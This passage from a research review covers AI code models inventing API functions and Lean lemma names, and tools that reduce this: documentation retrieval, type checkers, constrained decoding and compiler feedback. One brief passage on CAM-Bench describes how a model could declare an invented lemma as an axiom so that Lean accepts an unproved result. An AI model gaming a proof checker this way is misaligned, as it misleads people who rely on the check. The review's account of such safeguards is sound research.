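| Never | 93.66 | 78.67 | 38.58 | 66.40 |
| For every call | 54.63 | 53.33 | 47.94 | 51.45 |
| For doubtful calls only | 94.15 | 82.00 | 55.43 | 74.60 |

When GPT-4o received documentation for every call, its score on common functions fell by 39 points. All three of its scores were then close to 50 per cent, the rate at which the search found the right page. The model seems to have used whichever page it received, even when it could have written the correct call from memory. This is understandable, since the prompt told it to use the page as a reference and the wrong page still described a real function.

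The same row supports the idea that models fail on rare functions because they lack information. Once the answer depended on the supplied page instead of the model's memory, the gap between functions that are common in public code and those that are rare shrank from 55 points to 7.

StarCoder2-15B lost only 19 points on common functions. GPT-4o may have lost more because its training as an assistant taught it to follow the prompt closely, but nobody tested this. For StarCoder2-3B, documentation did harm on common functions unless the search was right more than 80 per cent of the time. On rare functions, even a poor search helped, because the model had few correct answers to lose. Showing two or more pages instead of one recovered part of the loss on common functions.

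The last row of the table shows a better solution, in which the program looked up documentation only for calls where the name was missing from the index or the model's confidence was below 0.8. GPT-4o did better on rare functions this way than with documentation for every call, presumably because it kept correct first drafts that a wrong page would have led it to change.

Both checks were useful. With the index check alone, StarCoder2-3B scored 85.37 per cent on common functions, slightly above its score without documentation. But it scored only 35.96 per cent on rare functions, compared with 46.07 per cent when it always received documentation. The index check misses calls to real but unsuitable functions, and low confidence can reveal some of those. With both checks, DeepSeekCoder-33B lost about 3 points on common functions, probably because the program flagged some valid calls.

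*Mitigating API Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Mali, 2026), a master's project at San José State University, combined similar methods on 7,784 tasks for 1,946 Amazon functions. Supplying a short summary of the function's arguments for every task raised the pass rate from 84.8 to 98.4 per cent. Selective lookups, followed by automatic repair of calls that failed a check, reached 98.63 per cent at 1.16 times the original cost. Most failures involved missing or invalid arguments. Mali did not group the tasks by how common the functions were, so the results don't show whether the gap between rare and common functions has narrowed since 2024.

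### Documentation for less common libraries

If scarce training data is the problem, documentation should also help more with obscure libraries than with popular ones. *CodeRAG-Bench* (2024) found this on a set of Python tasks. Documentation had limited benefit across the whole set, which mostly used common libraries, but with most search methods it improved GPT models' results by 20.3 to 40.1 per cent on the tasks that used the 20 least common ones.

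*When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on 1,017 functions from Polars, Ibis, GeoPandas and Ivy. Fewer than 100,000 Python files on GitHub import each of these libraries, compared with 5.3 million for the data-analysis library Pandas. Each model had to complete a line of code, such as a call to `ivy.add` that adds two arrays, so that it produced a given output. Giving the models documentation improved their results by 83 to 220 per cent.

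The researchers then deleted parts of the documentation to see which mattered most. Code examples helped more than descriptions or lists of arguments. However, the researchers had made each task by removing a line from one of these examples, and the documentation still contained the complete example, so the model could copy the missing line. They did this to measure the most that documentation could help, but programmers rarely find the exact line they need in a manual.

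In a separate experiment, they supplied a different example of the same function. They concluded that an example can mislead a model if it does not cover the intended use, and recommend that documentation include several varied examples. An example shows a function's name and arguments, so the result broadly agrees with CloudAPIBench, where the arguments made the largest difference.

Documentation also helped with 139 functions from Pandas. This may still be consistent with an effect of exposure, because a popular library can contain functions that hardly anyone uses.

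### Checking the code before it runs

Another approach is to let the model write from memory and check the result. A *type checker* reads a program without running it, works out what kind of value each variable holds, and compares each call with a description of the library. Given `requests.fetch(url)`, it can report that `requests` has no `fetch`.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested two type checkers for Python, Mypy and Pyright. They also used each library's documentation to generate a *grammar*, a set of rules for which text is allowed. A grammar for the NumPy library, for example, could specify which names may follow the prefix `np.` in a program. They applied these tools to code by six older or smaller models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. The six models used nonexistent library features in 8.1 to 40 per cent of their responses.

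The tools detected 14 to 85 per cent of those features, depending on the model and the benchmark. But in the 600 cases the researchers examined by hand, the type checkers often flagged a faulty program for the wrong reason.

| Benchmark | Flagged (%) | Flagged for the right reason (%) | Detectable in principle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7 | 37.6 | 77.0 |
| Odex | 19.0 | 4.0 | 70.5 |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0 | 10.0 | 48.5 |

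The last column shows how many cases the researchers estimate a better tool of this kind could catch. These cases are hard to catch in Python because a variable can hold different types of value as the program runs. Library descriptions can also be vague. NumPy's `random.choice` accepts only a one-dimensional list of options, but the description given to the type checkers omitted this limit, and they missed a call that passed a list of pairs.

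The grammar's rules applied only to calls that began with the library's name. They missed the nonexistent `punctuation_pattern` option because the program had imported `CountVectorizer` directly and called it without that prefix.

The ceiling of 48.5 to 77 per cent is probably too low for invented names alone, because the sample also includes errors caused by vague task descriptions or faulty tests, which a type checker can't detect. Mypy and the grammar did best on missing modules and failed imports, which can be detected just by looking up a name. But an invented package name can still pass that check if an attacker has registered it.

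Finding an error is easier than fixing it. The researchers asked OpenAI's o3-mini to repair the failed programs, both with and without a type checker's report. For GPT-4's answers on DS-1000, repair raised the share of programs that ran without an error from 76.8 per cent to between 82 and 85 per cent, but the share that gave the correct answer rose only from 47.7 to at most 49.3 per cent. A repair can remove a nonexistent name without finding the function that the task needed.

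### Blocking invalid names as the model writes

With *constrained decoding*, a program prevents the model from writing an invalid name in the first place. Before each token, it checks which tokens could continue a name on an approved list. It sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest:

new P(token) = P(token) / total probability of the allowed tokens.

Chen and colleagues, who measured hallucinations in a private Huawei project, built MARIN, a system of this kind for Java. It analyses a project's files to find which methods are available where the model has to write a call. It then stores their names in a *prefix tree*, where names that start with the same tokens share a branch. At each step, the branches show which tokens can come next.

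One of their examples comes from a simulation in which a character may react to an event. The program has to call a method on an object named `reaction`. The correct method is `willReact`, and the others available include `setReact`, `getCurrentActivity` and `setCurrentActivity`. CodeLlama-7B wrote `getReact`, which does not exist but follows the Java convention of starting such names with `get`.

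Blocking invalid tokens would not necessarily fix this mistake. The probabilities in this table are made up for illustration.

| Name | First token | Rest of the name | Whole name |
|---|---|---|---|
| `getReact` (does not exist) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.315 |
| `getCurrentActivity` (wrong method) | 0.42 | 0.0001 | 0.00004 |
| `willReact` (correct) | 0.004 | 0.95 | 0.0038 |

The program allows `get` as the first token because a real method starts with it, and the model gives `get` a higher probability than `will`. The program then blocks `React`, so the model can only continue with `getCurrentActivity`. The finished call is valid but returns the wrong information. The model generates this name even though it gives `willReact` as a whole about 90 times the probability of `getCurrentActivity`.

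Comparing whole names instead of single tokens would avoid the problem here, but it would not help if the model assigned the wrong method a higher probability from the start. In that case the constraint replaces an invented name, which the compiler would have caught, with the name of a real function that does the wrong job.

MARIN therefore also adds information to the prompt, including the available methods and an outline of related files. Chen and colleagues tested the two parts separately on six CodeLlama and DeepSeekCoder models. Their averages for 221 calls in the first half of a function imply roughly these hallucination rates, in per cent:

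| Prompt | Any token allowed | Invalid names blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished function only | 70 | 54 |
| Project information added | 29 | 17 |

Information alone lowered the rate by about 41 points and blocking alone by about 16, which again suggests the main problem was missing knowledge. The 54 per cent that remained with blocking alone presumably consisted largely of wrong arguments and unsuitable methods, which the study also counts as hallucinations. On Huawei's own projects and models, MARIN reduced the rate from about 85 to about 25 per cent. It added an average of only 0.022 seconds per call on the public projects.

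Constrained decoding worked less well for Miranda-Pena and colleagues, who used their Python grammars with three small models. On Odex, it reduced nonexistent features in all three. With Qwen3-8B, the share of responses containing them fell from 6.0 to 4.4 per cent, but the share of correct answers also fell, from 33.2 to 28.3 per cent. On the other two benchmarks, nonexistent features became more common in some models and less common in others. Constrained decoding also increased the average response time from 22 seconds to about 35.

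One task asked for a horizontal stem plot, a chart that draws a line to each data point, using the Matplotlib library. Without the constraint, the model passed `use_line_collection=True` to the plotting function, an option that the installed version did not accept. Older versions did, so the option was outdated rather than invented. With the constraint, the model used three real options for line and marker style, and the code was valid, but the plot was still vertical.

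### Finding lemmas after Lean rejects a name

*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses Lean's errors about unknown names to search for the right lemma. The model first writes five complete proofs. If Lean rejects them all, the system keeps the steps that Lean accepted, shows the model the error messages, and asks it to continue from those steps.

When Lean reports an unknown name, the system splits the name into words and compares them with the names and statements of 176,873 theorems in Mathlib. It then shows the model the three closest matches. Given `convexHull_eq_sInter`, a search like this would probably have found `convexHull_eq_iInter`, since the two names share nearly all their words.

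Acharya and colleagues give an example from a proof of Fermat's little theorem, which states that a prime number p divides aᵖ − a. Four of the five first attempts by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 cited a lemma that does not exist. One of the invented names was `ZMod.natCast_eq_zero_iff_dvd`, in which `dvd` stands for "divides". The real name in Mathlib is `ZMod.natCast_eq_zero_iff`, with nothing after `iff`. The model used the real name in its next attempt, and Lean accepted the proof.

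In a trial on ten theorems, the model used one of the suggested names in 23 of 32 cases. The suggestions were therefore often relevant, but the proofs may not have depended on them. On the main test of 244 competition problems, the system proved 212 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 202 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Without the lemma search, it proved one fewer with each model. Repeated runs of the full system differed by up to two theorems, so this difference could be due to chance.

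Error messages mattered more. Without them and the rejected attempts to look at, Claude Haiku 5.5 proved four fewer theorems and GPT-6 Luna proved five fewer. A model can often respond to an unknown name without finding the right one, for instance by using a command such as `simp` that searches for lemmas itself. Competition problems also rarely need obscure parts of Mathlib, so the search might help more with other kinds of problems.

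The study also gives a rough idea of how often recent models invent lemma names. Claude Haiku 5.5 failed to prove 69 theorems in its first five attempts, and for 14 of them, at least one attempt stopped at a nonexistent lemma. For GPT-6 Luna, the figure was 11 out of 95. More of the failures involved arithmetic steps that Lean's automatic commands could not complete, or proofs that left something unproved.

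### Search compared with compiler feedback

In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of search and compiler feedback separately. They asked GPT-5.2 to translate 400 graduate-level theorems from English into Lean, without proving them. The search tool let the model look up symbols in Mathlib, and the compiler tool showed it Lean's error messages.

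| Tools | Compiles (%) | Compiles and keeps the meaning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.25 | 19.75 |
| Search only | 45.50 | 33.00 |
| Compiler only | 91.50 | 61.25 |
| Both | 87.25 | 62.00 |

Search helped a lot when the model had no compiler, but made almost no difference to the final result when it had one. The compiler already reports which names do not exist, and the model can use it to test alternatives. Part of the compiler's advantage may come from extra attempts, because the model had only one attempt with neither tool but could take up to 24 steps with at least one. These tasks also depend mainly on definitions, which are fewer and more widely used than lemmas, so search may be more useful for writing proofs.

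With the compiler alone, about 30 per cent of the translations compiled but did not match the original theorem. Checking names and types can't reveal this kind of error. GPT-5.2 checked whether the meaning matched, and a Lean expert who reviewed 138 of the accepted translations agreed on all but three.

Developers of Lean systems now include instructions for handling unknown names in their prompts. Acharya and colleagues' prompt tells the model to use one of the suggested names or avoid citing lemmas by name. The prompt in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) tells the model to describe the fact it needs in plain language and search for that instead of relying on an invented name, which may share few words with the real one. The model must also consider whether the error came from a missing prefix or an earlier mistake in the code.

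*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) tells its agents to search for a lemma in Mathlib's files, then on its documentation website. It also recommends Lean commands such as `exact?`, which look for a lemma that proves the current statement, so the agent doesn't need to know the name. The instructions also say that Mathlib's naming style "lets you guess names", which is consistent with the advice to search if the agent uses its guess as a search term and checks it before use.

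*CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of applied mathematics, covers the case where the library has no suitable lemma. Its prompt requires the model to define what is missing before using it, and forbids the commands `sorry` and `axiom`. Without the ban on `axiom`, a model could declare an invented lemma as an *axiom*, which Lean accepts without proof, and the unknown name would no longer cause an error.

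### Proofs with millions of lines

Compiler feedback greatly reduces the cost of a wrong name. If each citation has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, a single attempt at a proof with 1,000 citations has about 1 chance in 2 × 10²² of getting them all right. An agent that checks each citation as it goes has to replace only the wrong ones. To get k correct citations with an error rate of p, it needs to write on average

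k / (1 − p),

which comes to about 1,053 for this proof. The calculation assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success. A model that keeps repeating the same wrong name would never finish, and lemma search is most useful in that situation.

AI has completed a proof far longer than this. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of Lean, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. *AIProver* reports that Claude wrote it in eleven days, producing six billion tokens, while mathematicians supplied the formal statements to prove and stayed involved. It also reports that this much output, at the prices of leading models, costs more than a typical academic budget allows. Meta's AutoformBot has formalized 26 textbooks, and its developers also consider human involvement essential.

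Every lemma cited in the Fermat proof must exist, either in a library or in the proof itself, because Lean would otherwise have rejected the proof. Invented names therefore no longer prevent an AI system from completing a very long proof, although correcting them still takes time and tokens. It is not known how much of Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem went into these corrections.

Readers of such a proof still need to check which axioms it uses. Trail of Bits, a security company, used a bug in Lean to make a few lines of code pass as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The trick relied on an option that makes Lean accept the results of compiled code without checking them. Lean's `#print axioms` command revealed the extra axiom, and the developers have since fixed the bug.

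### Whether coding agents read the documentation

Agents that write ordinary software can also run their code and read the error messages, but they have to decide when to consult documentation. Vercel, which makes the web framework Next.js, tested this with functions from version 16 that were too new to be in the models' training data. In Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, a coding agent passed 53 per cent of the tests without documentation.

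Giving the agent a documentation package to open when needed made no difference to this score, because the agent did not open it in 56 per cent of cases. An explicit instruction to use the package raised the score to 79 per cent. The wording of the instruction also mattered. When told to read the documentation first, the agent wrote one page correctly but missed a change to the project's settings that the new feature required. It made both changes when told to explore the project first.

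The agent passed every test when Vercel put an 8-kilobyte index of the documentation in `AGENTS.md`, a file whose contents are always in the agent's prompt. The index listed where to find each topic, so the agent could open the relevant page. It also included an instruction to prefer the documentation to memory.

The index helped other models too. Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* gives results from March 2026 for twelve combinations of model and coding tool on 21 tasks. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

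| Model | Without documentation | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67 | 100 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 52 | 62 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19 | 52 |

One task is worth almost 5 points, so small differences between models mean little. The scores in the second column may be slightly too high, because they seem to combine the tasks an agent passed with documentation and those it had already passed without documentation. The scores cover every kind of failure, including the use of older functions, and do not show how many failed programs contained invented names. Even so, all twelve combinations improved, by as much as 33 points, which fits the earlier evidence that models mostly lack information about new functions rather than the ability to use them.

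Outside such tests, agents seem to read API references rarely. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) examined 557 real coding sessions, in which agents read, searched or edited documentation 3,033 times. About 40 of these actions (1.3 per cent) involved API references. Most involved instructions written for the agents or notes the agents had made themselves. Only 7.5 per cent of the actions followed a failure, and the study found no case of an agent explicitly checking its code against documentation.

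These figures miss some lookups because Gao and Chen counted only files within each project. Their count would not include an agent reading a library's website in a browser or the descriptions inside its source code.
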